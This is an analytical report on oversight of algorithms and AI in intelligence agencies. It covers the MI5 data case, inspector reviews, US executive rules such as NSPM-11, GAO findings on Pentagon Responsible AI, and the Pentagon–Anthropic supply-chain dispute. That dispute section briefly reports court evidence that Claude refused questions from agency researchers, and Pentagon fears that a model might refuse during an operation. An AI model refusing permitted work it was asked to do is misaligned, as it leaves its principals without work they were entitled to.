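| November 2014 | Officials record that MI5 keeps a vast amount of data it does not need | Eight days later, the Interception of Communications Commissioner inspects MI5 and finds a good level of compliance |
| January 2016 | Staff find that data may be sitting in "ungoverned spaces" | MI5 does not tell the commissioner |
| December 2016 to March 2017 | Staff write that MI5 cannot adequately assure outsiders that it handles information lawfully | MI5 reports a "red" compliance risk to the Home Office, the ministry responsible for it, which does not find out what the risk is |
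| October 2018 | Board members hear that systems are not handling data as the law requires | MI5 tells the Home Office that the risk is now amber and that it need not brief the new Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
| February 2019 | MI5 acts on internal advice to report the problem | MI5 briefs the Commissioner |

The fault came to light because MI5 reported it, almost three years late. The Tribunal had no evidence that any officer had tried to hide information, but it called the delay a serious misjudgement. The 2014 inspection had missed the problem, and so had the Home Office and the judicial commissioners who approved MI5's warrants.

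The Home Office asked so few questions partly because of the word "risk". The official responsible for overseeing MI5 testified that he took entries in the risk register to mean problems that might arise, not breaches that had already happened. Against this background, the Tribunal criticised the treatment of unlawful failures as "high legal risk". The same confusion could easily arise with an algorithm, so a reviewer who finds the entry "risk of inaccurate alerts" in a register should ask how many inaccurate alerts there have been.

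Adrian Fulford, then the Commissioner, sent inspectors in within three weeks of learning of the problem. On 5 April 2019 he ruled that MI5 had undoubtedly handled the data unlawfully, and warned that his commissioners would probably refuse new warrants unless MI5 could show that it would handle the material properly. By October his inspectors considered MI5's arrangements adequate, although the deletion of old data was still at an early stage. The government also commissioned an independent review, and MI5 set up a compliance programme.

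The Tribunal ruled that warrants issued from late 2014 to April 2019 had been unlawful, because they did not meet the legal requirements for safeguarding data. It also found that the Home Secretary had acted irrationally by not asking about the reported risk. But it refused to quash the warrants or order MI5 to destroy everything it had unlawfully kept. MI5 had been entitled to collect the data and had kept only a small proportion of it for too long. Destroying it all would have damaged national security, and identifying every affected warrant would have been impractical.

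Liberty's *Mass surveillance and Snoopers' Charter* concludes that safeguards are clearly inadequate if agencies can knowingly breach them for years undetected. The Tribunal thought that events from 2019 onwards had shown the Commissioner and the current law to be effective. The Tribunal is right about correction, since the threat to refuse warrants achieved in months what years of internal papers had not. But no outside body found the problem independently, so Liberty is right about detection. An inspector who does not run her own searches for data past its deletion date may not learn of a breach until the agency decides to tell her.

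### Reviews of AI by inspectors

In both cases the unlawful act was keeping data, and a reviewer can establish this without understanding any software. Inspectors have only recently begun to review AI itself. Horsley summarises an inquiry into six agencies, published in May 2024 by Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. The agencies used AI mainly to help analysts with large and complex datasets and did not let it act or decide on its own. The Inspector-General identified no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights, but recommended that the agencies refine their rules for approving AI and make their systems more transparent and easier to audit.

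This is moderately reassuring, but the inquiry was preliminary and dealt mostly with policies and governance. A model can wrongly flag thousands of people even under good policies, and an inspector cannot rule that out if the system is hard to audit.

Horsley also reports that a working group of oversight bodies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) found such reviews difficult. Vetted specialists are scarce, and inspectors and agencies can disagree about which standard applies where the law exempts intelligence agencies from AI rules. A small country's agency may also use a partner's tool without understanding how it works.

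Horsley's 2024 survey was the groundwork for a separate review of New Zealand's two agencies, the NZSIS and the GCSB. He said he would look into why neither had signed the country's Algorithm Charter, in which public bodies promise to use algorithms transparently and accountably.

In Canada, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) replaced SIRC in 2019 and can review national security work in any federal department. By January 2026 it had begun a review of how Canadian security agencies use and govern AI. An earlier review covered a simpler form of target discovery, in which the Canada Border Services Agency compares air passengers' data with indicators of risk to decide whom to examine more closely. NSIRA found that the border agency had not consistently shown adequate justification for its indicators, which created a risk of discrimination. It also found that officers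 did not document their choices well enough for anyone to verify that they had followed the rules. Reviewers will find it much harder to reconstruct decisions based on a neural network than these, which were based on written indicators.

### Judging the quality of analysis

An inspector of legality does not normally ask whether an assessment was any good. In the United States, officials evaluate this under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Congress had demanded common standards after the agencies' mistaken judgments about Iraqi weapons. The directive requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards of tradecraft, several of which bear directly on machine-assisted work:

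- Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. For an alert, this should include which model produced it and how often that model is wrong.
- They must separate information from assumptions and judgments. A summary written by a language model belongs in neither category until someone has compared it with the original reports.
- They must consider alternatives. The man near the suspect's phone may be a courier, a neighbour or a colleague, but a model that produces only a risk score gives no hint of the other explanations.
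- They must explain why a judgment has changed. If a country's threat rating rises because engineers updated the model, readers need to know that nothing has happened in the country itself.
- They must express uncertainty clearly, using a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "almost no chance" means 1 to 5 per cent.

Only 3.5 per cent of the alerts from the first tool in the earlier table were correct. Using the scale, an analyst with nothing but such an alert would have to write that there is almost no chance the man is a target. To call him a likely target, she would need further evidence that is about 34 times as common among real targets as among people the tool wrongly flags. That evidence must also be independent of the alert. If the model has already used his travel records, she cannot count the same journeys again.

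Horsley noted in 2024 that nothing required agencies to identify analysis derived from AI. Directive 203 partly requires this because it covers analytic methods, which include models. A label such as "AI-assisted" would not satisfy the directive, because the same label would apply whether AI had corrected the spelling or produced a list of suspects.

The directive also expects judgments to be accurate, which evaluators can check only later. One method is to group old judgments by the probability words analysts used. Of 200 events that analysts called "very likely", which means 80 to 95 per cent, between 160 and 190 should have happened. Evaluators could run this check separately on reports written with and without a model. The comparison would be rough, because analysts may use the model for easier questions, and many intelligence judgments are never clearly shown to be right or wrong.

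The CIA's planned software for comparing drafts with tradecraft standards should catch missing source descriptions and vague wording. It is much less likely to catch a well-written error, especially if the same model both wrote and checked the draft. Reviewers should therefore start from the original reports when they grade a sample.

### Who is responsible for a wrong result

When a machine-assisted report is wrong, several people have usually contributed to it. Horsley warns that blame may fall on the nearest decision-maker, who had no influence over how the algorithm worked, or that nobody may be able to determine who was accountable. A fair version of the tiers that Zhang and Ma propose would assign responsibility according to what each person could control.

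| Who | What they control | What to ask them | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design, training data and tests | Did you know of this weakness, or should you have? | Sources of training data, test results |
| Supplier | The version delivered and later updates | Did you change the model without notice? | Contract, version history |
| Analyst | How she reads the alert and what she writes | Did you check what you could in the time you had? | Prompt, output, files opened, edits |
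| Manager | Thresholds, deadlines and staffing | Did you leave enough time for proper checks? | Settings, approvals, workload figures |
| Minister | Permission, policy and resources | What did you ask when you heard of a problem? | Submissions, minutes of meetings |

The Canadian and British cases both ended without a finding against any individual. In *CSIS Director Statement regarding the Operational Data Analysis Centre* (Coulombe, 2016), the CSIS director stressed that the service had reached its reading of the law together with the Department of Justice. A task force had proposed keeping the data, lawyers had interpreted the law, a minister had heard about the programme, and another lawyer had presented the new warrant wording, so each could say that someone else was responsible.

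The Investigatory Powers Tribunal found "widespread corporate failure" at both MI5 and the Home Office (Reuters, 2023), and said it would be unfair to single out the people who happened to appear in the case. Not singling them out was probably fair to them, but managers may learn from it that nobody answers personally for ignoring a warning. The records also had gaps. In February 2017 a Home Office official met MI5 specifically to discuss the red risk, but nobody took minutes, and the official later remembered the meeting only in general terms.

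Responsibility is easier to assign in advance. In 2016 CSIS asked for a change to its warrants so that "service employees" could decide which intercepted information to keep, a decision that until then belonged to a regional director general or a designated person. In *X (Re)* (2016), the Federal Court rejected the change because it would have weakened accountability. The judge allowed CSIS to give the work to specific individuals but not to a class of employees, and the regional director general had to remain fully accountable. The same rule would suit algorithms well. For each tool, an agency could name the person who sets the threshold, the person who accepts a new version and the person who can switch it off.

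A minister should not have to answer for every wrong alert. But if officials told her that a tool was wrong 96 times in 100 and she approved its use for refusing permits, she should answer for that decision.

### Reconstructing a result

A reviewer cannot assign responsibility without knowing what the system did on the day. For the courier report, she would need:

- the exact version of the model, with its settings and alert threshold;
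- the man's records and any others the model used, as they stood at the time;
- for a language model, the analyst's prompt, any hidden instructions and the documents the system retrieved;
- the original output, before anyone edited it;
- the audit log entry for the run, and a list of everyone who received the result;
- the analyst's reasons and the final report.

With these she can run the model again. If it flags the man as before, she can remove one record at a time to find out which one led to the alert. Perhaps the alert disappears when she deletes the location data from the block of flats where he and the suspect both live.

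Language models make errors harder to review because many of them choose words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. An agency therefore has to save the original answer, since it may never get it again. Repeating the question can still help locate the fault. If the model wrongly names a man as a courier in 95 out of 100 runs, the fault probably lies in the model or the documents. If it names him in only seven, the analyst happened to receive an unusual answer, and the agency should ask why she relied on a single run.

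Powell and Oswald suggest a contract clause on preserving a copy of the system. The clause matters most for closed models, because without it a reviewer may find that the model used for a report no longer exists.

Good records can also settle whether the outcome would have been the same without the mistake, as agencies often argue. In the MI5 case, the government argued that the Home Secretary would very probably have issued the warrants anyway, with extra conditions. The Tribunal replied that nobody could reconstruct how years of human decisions would have gone. With software, a reviewer can sometimes correct the error, run the same version on the same data, and see whether it still flags the man. She would not learn what the analyst or the immigration official would have decided, but she would know whether they would have received his name.

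Keeping evidence conflicts with deleting data, and MI5 broke the law by keeping too much. A workable compromise is to preserve a small file for each alert that led to action against someone, containing the records behind the alert and the model's version number. The agency would need to keep only one copy of each model version. Only reviewers could open these files, and the agency would destroy them when the time for complaints had passed. For alerts that analysts dismissed, the agency could delete the personal records and keep the totals.

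### Why remedies are rare

If an algorithm flags a permit applicant and the ministry refuses his application, he will probably never complain about the algorithm because he does not know it flagged him. The ministry may tell him only that it refused his application on security grounds. Some countries address this problem by telling people about past surveillance, and others by letting them complain without proof.

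German agencies must inform people after intercepting their communications, unless this would endanger the purpose of the surveillance. The G10 Commission has to approve longer delays, and after five years it can decide that the agency need never tell them. Five years after using certain powers against someone, Dutch services must consider whether they can tell that person. Both duties arise from collecting data about a person, so an alert from data the agency already held does not in itself trigger either.

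Britain has no general duty to notify. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must tell a person about a serious error, meaning one that caused significant prejudice or harm, if doing so is in the public interest. A breach of human rights does not by itself make an error serious. The refused permit might well meet this test, but only if an inspector connected the refusal with the alert.

The rules on standing, which determine who may bring a case, also vary. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints from people who cannot prove they were watched, although it has required them to show that their personal situation puts them at potential risk. In France, anyone can ask the CNCTR to check for unlawful surveillance. The United States is much stricter. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers, journalists and campaigners lacked standing because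 they could not show that interception of their communications was "certainly impending". A person flagged by a secret algorithm would find this almost impossible to show.

The remedies available to a successful complainant also differ. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal can quash warrants, order agencies to destroy records and award compensation. The complaints department of the Dutch CTIVD can also make binding decisions. In Canada, someone with a complaint about CSIS must first write to its director. NSIRA can then investigate, but it can only make recommendations.

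The MI5 case shows how little even a successful claim may achieve for individuals. Liberty and Privacy International sued in the public interest, not because they knew of anyone MI5 had harmed. The Tribunal awarded no compensation, partly because it had no evidence that anyone had suffered harm. This lack of evidence is only weak evidence that nobody did, since people did not know MI5 had kept their data and so could not come forward. The Tribunal described its public judgment as part of the remedy. That is reasonable for a general failure, but it would do little to help a man without a residence permit.

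Complaints bodies also depend on what agencies tell them. Privacy International brought an earlier case in 2015 about how the agencies handled bulk data. The Tribunal later found that during that case MI5 had not disclosed a substantial failure in its use of bulk communications data. The Tribunal learned of the problems only through a letter in June 2019, nearly three years after its first judgment, and has since had to consider whether to reopen the case.

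An agency should have to notify a person when an algorithm's alert contributed to a decision against them, as soon as doing so would no longer endanger an operation. This would be better than notifying everyone the algorithm flags. If a tool produced 50,000 wrong alerts, the agency would have to send 50,000 alarming letters, most of them to people whose files an analyst closed within minutes, and real targets would learn what had given them away. The agency should also have to send a correction to everyone who received the report.

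An oversight body could also look for victims itself, by drawing 200 wrong alerts at random each year and tracing what happened to the people concerned. If 3 per cent of wrong alerts led to some harm, it would expect to find about six cases, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 400. It would need access to the files of the immigration ministry, the police and anyone else who had received the agency's reports.

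## The United States and oversight run by the executive

American intelligence agencies do not need outside approval before they use an algorithm. The general rules for federal AI exempt national security systems, so the rules for intelligence come mainly from presidential memoranda, which a president can withdraw alone. Congress has legislated on a few points, such as the documents an agency must obtain when it buys AI. The agencies mostly apply the rules to themselves, and outsiders examine the results later.

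### Who acts at each stage

Suppose an agency buys commercial travel records and wants to run a model on them to find possible terrorists. Seven officials or institutions might have a say.

| Who | When | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency lawyers | Before and during use | Decide whether the agency may hold the data and run the model | They work for the agency |
| Chief AI officer | Before and during use | Set testing rules and keep an inventory of systems | Many of the duties depend on presidential policy |
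| Privacy and civil liberties officer | Before and during use | Advise on safeguards and report to Congress | The agency's head can overrule the advice |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Before use, with reports of breaches later | Approve or reject the rules for some collection and searches | Has no role in purchased data |
| Inspector general | Mostly afterwards | Investigate, and report to the agency's head and Congress | Can only recommend changes |
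| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Mostly afterwards | Examine counter-terrorism programmes and publish advice | Cannot give orders |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Mostly afterwards | Demand information, change budgets and propose laws | Depend on what agencies tell them |

The agency's own lawyers and officers would decide this case among themselves. In Britain, a judicial commissioner would normally have to approve keeping the same dataset.

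The surveillance court matters most for Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. About once a year, the court reviews the rules for choosing targets, searching the collected communications and protecting Americans' information, but it does not approve each target. Government lawyers check whether agency staff follow the rules, and they report breaches to the court.

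*A new report on section 702 of FISA* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) summarises figures on these checks that the privacy board's staff published in spring 2026. The FBI followed the latest rules on searching for Americans 98.5 per cent of the time, and the number of such searches fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. At that rate, about 110 of the 2025 searches would have broken the rules. That is a good record, although the staff worried that agents had become reluctant to run searches they were allowed to run. The figures do not cover how often a search pointed to the wrong person.

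The staff also described a menu in the FBI's search software that let agents narrow their results to particular people, some of them possibly Americans. Nobody had originally treated this as a separate search, but the Justice Department later decided that it was one, and the FBI now records and restricts it as one. Language models will raise the same question far more often. An officer who asks a model to summarise what one person wrote in a large set of messages has in effect searched for that person, even if the log records only a request for a summary.

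Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence*. Democrats had abandoned a deal to renew it because President Trump had put Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence experience, in temporary charge of the intelligence community. It had still not been renewed by 28 July, when the Senate confirmed Clayton as Pulte's successor, and CBS News expected the lapse to continue for a while, in *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as Trump's next intelligence chief*. The surveillance does not stop at once, because approvals the court has already given remain valid until they expire.

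Inspectors general work inside an agency but also report to Congress. The CIA's director can stop an investigation by the agency's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain why to the intelligence committees. Inspectors general have also become easier to remove in practice. *Watching the Watchers* (Hendrix, 2025) notes that the administration dismissed several across the government in its first weeks, in a way that federal judges thought was likely illegal.

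The congressional committees have the strongest powers of any outside body, but they can investigate only the models they know about. Julia Curlee, in a Lawfare article summarised in Dog Shirt Daily's *A #GreekChorus Foundation Update*, accuses the administration of claiming sweeping authority to withhold information that oversight requires. She wants the Congress elected in November 2026, in which Democrats will control both chambers, to pass reforms that keep the committees informed. An opposition majority has more reason to look for faults, but it still needs that information.

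### The privacy board after the dismissals

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the attacks of September 2001 to balance counter-terrorism against privacy. The board has five seats, and its staff can see classified records and question officials, which makes it the nearest American equivalent to the European oversight commissions. But its remit is mainly counter-terrorism, so it may not cover an algorithm used to look for foreign spies.

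In early 2025 Trump dismissed all three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a Republican appointee, remained. She said that the board was "open for business" but acknowledged that it could not officially open new projects with fewer than three members. Its staff could continue existing work, so the 2026 report on Section 702 came from the staff.

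Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. They argued that members who could lose their posts for criticising the government would no longer give candid advice. The government replied that the law creating the board did not protect members from removal, unlike the laws behind some other independent bodies. A federal judge ruled for LeBlanc and Felten in May 2025, according to AP's *Federal judge blocks Trump's firing of two Democratic members* (2025).

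The case was still before an appeals court in November 2026. The members' lawyer argued there that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a clause from its statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, supports the members and warns that the outcome could affect other agencies.

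Their position has become harder to defend since June 2026. According to *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (Hoff, 2026), the Supreme Court concluded that month that presidents have unlimited authority to dismiss members of independent agencies. The members might still argue that their board is different because it only investigates and advises.

The dismissals also make the board's favourable findings less persuasive. The staff report on Section 702 may be accurate, but sceptics would be more likely to trust it if members from both parties had examined and adopted it.

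### The framework of October 2024

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. It urged agencies to adopt AI faster, and its title, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, begins with advancing American leadership. An accompanying framework set the limits. It divided uses of AI into groups:

- **Banned uses.** Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They also could not distribute intelligence analysis that rested solely on AI output without warning the reader.
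- **High-impact uses.** These included classifying a person as a suspected terrorist in order to inform decisions about, for instance, entry to the country. They were allowed under stricter conditions.

Before a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the purpose, expected benefit, data and risks, and test the system under realistic conditions. Someone who had not developed the system had to evaluate it. Once it was running, the agency had to monitor it and train the people who used it. Agencies also had to inventory their high-impact systems every year.

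The travel-records model would have needed this treatment. The framework covered the first two stages of oversight quite well on paper. But it gave no one outside the executive the power to refuse a system, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive the conditions for up to a year at a time if meeting them would seriously impede critical work. Such waivers are reasonable in an emergency, but an official who depends on the agency's head is a poor judge of what counts as an emergency.

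The ban on unlabelled AI analysis was still in force in April 2026, when the CIA announced its first AI-generated report. If no human contributed to that report, it should have carried a warning. The public accounts do not mention whether it did.

### The memorandum of June 2026

Trump replaced Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets four goals for the military and the intelligence agencies: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption means getting the newest models to staff quickly, and adaptation means using commercial or open-source models from several suppliers. Assurance and accountability concern oversight.

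The assurance clause requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test it. "Controllable" means that someone can monitor how a system operates and correct it when necessary. A controllable system can therefore be supervised during use, but an agency could buy one and assign nobody to supervise it.

The accountability clause forbids agencies to develop or use AI for censorship, ideological bias, or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The last prohibition adds little, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for compliance, but the head of a large agency will rarely know whether a particular model works.

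| | Framework of 2024 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | A specific list | Censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Riskier uses | A list, with extra conditions | Left to a later governance policy |
| Testing before use | Required in detail for high-impact uses | Required in general, with methods to follow |
| Monitoring during use | Required for high-impact uses | Systems must allow it |
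| Inventory | Yearly, for high-impact uses | Left to the governance policy |
| Waivers | Exempt a system from safeguards for up to a year | Exempt a supplier from losing its contracts for up to a year |

The governance policy therefore matters more than the memorandum. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems had until 3 September to issue the policy, and were to make it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies in memorandum M-25-21. Those rules require testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact AI. A policy that followed them closely would restore much of the 2024 framework.

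M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI could miss target discovery. The definition covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. An agency could say that its model only suggests names and that analysts make the decisions, even if the analysts accept nearly every suggestion.

A classified annex was due on the same day as the governance policy. By 3 October, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI to White House officials, who would review them before any publication. It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. Even if they did, outsiders may never see the annex or the more sensitive testing methods.

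The Director's office has to help write many of these documents while losing staff. It had cut its workforce by nearly 30 per cent by August 2025, and MeriTalk reports four more rounds of layoffs in the summer of 2026. Clayton told senators that the office should stay lean and concentrate on oversight and coordination. That would suit its new tasks if it keeps people who know how to test a model.

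### The arguments for speed and for safeguards

The administration's main argument is that slow adoption is itself a danger. NSPM-11 blames earlier governments for undue bureaucracy and dependence on single suppliers, while rivals use AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises advanced systems for soldiers and intelligence staff, and responsible use of those systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

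This argument has some merit. An analyst who waits a year for a translation model misses material she could have read, and no oversight body counts that loss. Some outside groups also welcomed parts of the memorandum. Rocco praised it on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, and pointed to its updated policies and plans to recruit technical staff. Better technical staff would help with oversight as well as adoption.

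Speed matters much less for some tools than for others. If a model will label people as suspected terrorists, a few weeks' delay for testing does little harm compared with years of wrong alerts. The 2024 framework accordingly applied most of its conditions only to high-impact uses. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. This slightly exaggerates the caution of the earlier policy, which also promoted adoption, but it correctly describes the change in priorities.

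Four days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, criticised it in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC objects that agencies have lost a detailed framework and received only a general instruction to respect rights. It also points out that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections extend to many non-citizens in the United States.

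EPIC is right that the memorandum has no equivalent of the old list of banned uses. But EPIC made its criticism before the governance policy was due, so the criticism does not show that agencies would permanently lack detailed rules. Its point about citizens is fair but limited, because a memorandum cannot remove rights that come from the Constitution or a statute. Staff may still take the memorandum's wording as a sign of whose rights deserve attention.

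A basic weakness of both memoranda is that they tell agencies how to behave but create no right that a wrongly flagged person could enforce in court. NSPM-11 states this expressly. Such rules may also have little time to become routine, since Trump replaced the 2024 framework after about 20 months. An agency can hardly build a reliable process for testing models if the definition of a risky model changes with each president.

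### What auditors found at the Pentagon

The best recent evidence on whether American agencies follow their own AI rules comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department contains several intelligence agencies and runs Maven, software that finds objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. The report does not cover the whole intelligence community, since the CIA and the FBI are outside the department.

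In 2021 the department adopted six tenets of "Responsible AI", which include oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks, and the auditors found 29 of them incomplete in April 2026. The auditors also surveyed officials in ten parts of the department about one AI project each, from the 378 the department had reported. The projects included target recognition and agentic AI.

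Most of the ten had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the less comfortable answers:

- Six officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

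The six who identified risks are not necessarily a bad sign, since a team that looks for risks should find some. The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may not have planned monitoring yet. But engineers have to decide early what a system will record, and a system built without suitable logs is difficult to monitor.

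The survey is good evidence that these problems exist, but its sample is too small to estimate how common they are. The auditors selected the ten projects rather than drawing them at random, and even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. Officials may also describe their own work generously.

The findings on staffing are firmer because they do not depend on a sample. The division that promotes Responsible AI had permission to fill ten posts but had filled three by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was being restructured. That office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the official in charge of research and engineering.

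The department's working council on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time. The auditors recommended a written charter for the council and action on staffing. They also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

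The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after publication. The tenets are hard to enforce. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said they came from a memo, not a formal department instruction. If three people have to promote voluntary rules across 378 projects, or 126 each, they will probably miss some.

### When a supplier sets the limits

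Suppliers can also restrict an algorithm before an agency uses it. They can forbid certain uses in the contract, and the developer can train the model to refuse them. No law gives companies this role, but their terms are among the few limits on American intelligence AI that come from outside the government.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested how long such limits can last. In 2024, the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon later sought permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens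 Federal AI Procurement*. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* adds that the company's concern was about surveillance of Americans.

The word "lawful" provides only limited protection. American agencies can buy some kinds of personal data that they would need a warrant to demand, and no general law requires them to get fresh permission to analyse that data with a new model. A contract that allows all lawful uses could therefore let an agency search purchased records on millions of Americans. Anthropic's terms might have prevented such a search.

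After the negotiations failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Trump and Hegseth also told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it, even on unrelated business, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

The Pentagon worried that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supports the Pentagon's position. In its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not both supply an essential tool and keep control over its lawful military uses. Anthropic replied that the government was punishing it for disagreeing in public.

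Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic in a court filing. They argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it, since the formal determination came four days later. They also warned that companies would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them excluded.

The Pentagon has good reason to avoid a tool that may fail when soldiers need it. That mainly justifies buying a different tool, and is a much weaker reason to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

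Anthropic's position also has weaknesses, whatever the merits of its two exclusions. A company usually cannot see what an agency does with classified data, so it may not notice a breach of its terms. It can change those terms for commercial reasons, and the public cannot vote it out. An agency can also switch to a less demanding competitor. Such terms can delay a harmful use, but they are a poor substitute for a law that defines mass surveillance and an oversight body that can look for it.

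Two courts reached different results because the government made its supply chain risk designations under two laws. In August 2026 the California court found the designation under one law invalid and an unconstitutional act of retaliation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

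The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. As Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the judges accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. They held that this law did not require the company to have a hostile motive, though the dissenting judge thought it did. Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

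Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to reject the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the second law remains in place unless the company wins.

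NSPM-11 would prevent many such disputes in future contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless the agency head grants a waiver. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* interprets this as an order to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That is probably the intention, although the text does not mention usage terms. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy is more explicit and calls for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

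The rule on changes helps oversight because it should stop suppliers from updating a closed model overnight after an agency has tested it. The rule against blocking a system weakens oversight because it removes an outside check and leaves the decision about a lawful but harmful use entirely to the agency.

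## How secrecy limits each stage

Agencies keep secret most facts about their algorithms and some of the rules for using them, such as the classified annex to NSPM-11. They do this for several reasons, and who is excluded depends on the reason. For example, a security clearance lets an inspector read a classified file but does not help her understand a neural network.

Classification protects sources and methods. If an agency admits that it can search a certain airline's bookings, it reveals that somebody gave, sold or leaked them to it. Agencies also hide detection criteria because targets could evade them. A group that knew an algorithm looked for phones that call only one another could defeat it by calling an outside number once a week. The need to hide criteria weakens with time, since criteria that an agency dropped ten years ago are much less useful to an opponent than current ones.

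The third-party rule bars an agency from passing on a foreign partner's intelligence without the partner's consent. It is harder to overcome than ordinary classification because the agency's own government cannot lift it alone. Suppliers also withhold code and training data as trade secrets, but an agency can often prevent this through its contract with them.

A neural network can be hard to understand even when nothing about it is secret, but an inspector can still count its mistakes without being able to explain them.

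| | Before use | During use | After the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified sources and methods | Only cleared people can test the tool | Inspectors may see only some of the logs | A wronged person does not see the evidence |
| Hidden detection criteria | Outside experts cannot criticise the criteria | Few analysts know what triggers an alert | Published judgments leave the criteria out |
| Third-party rule | The agency may not say where a partner's data or model came from | Inspectors lose sight of data sent abroad | The partner can refuse disclosure |
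| Trade secrets | The supplier withholds its training data | Updates arrive without an explanation | The supplier resists handing over code |
| Opacity of the model | Tests show how often it errs, but not why | Staff notice a change in results but not its cause | A reviewer can repeat the result but may find no reason for it |

### The double black box

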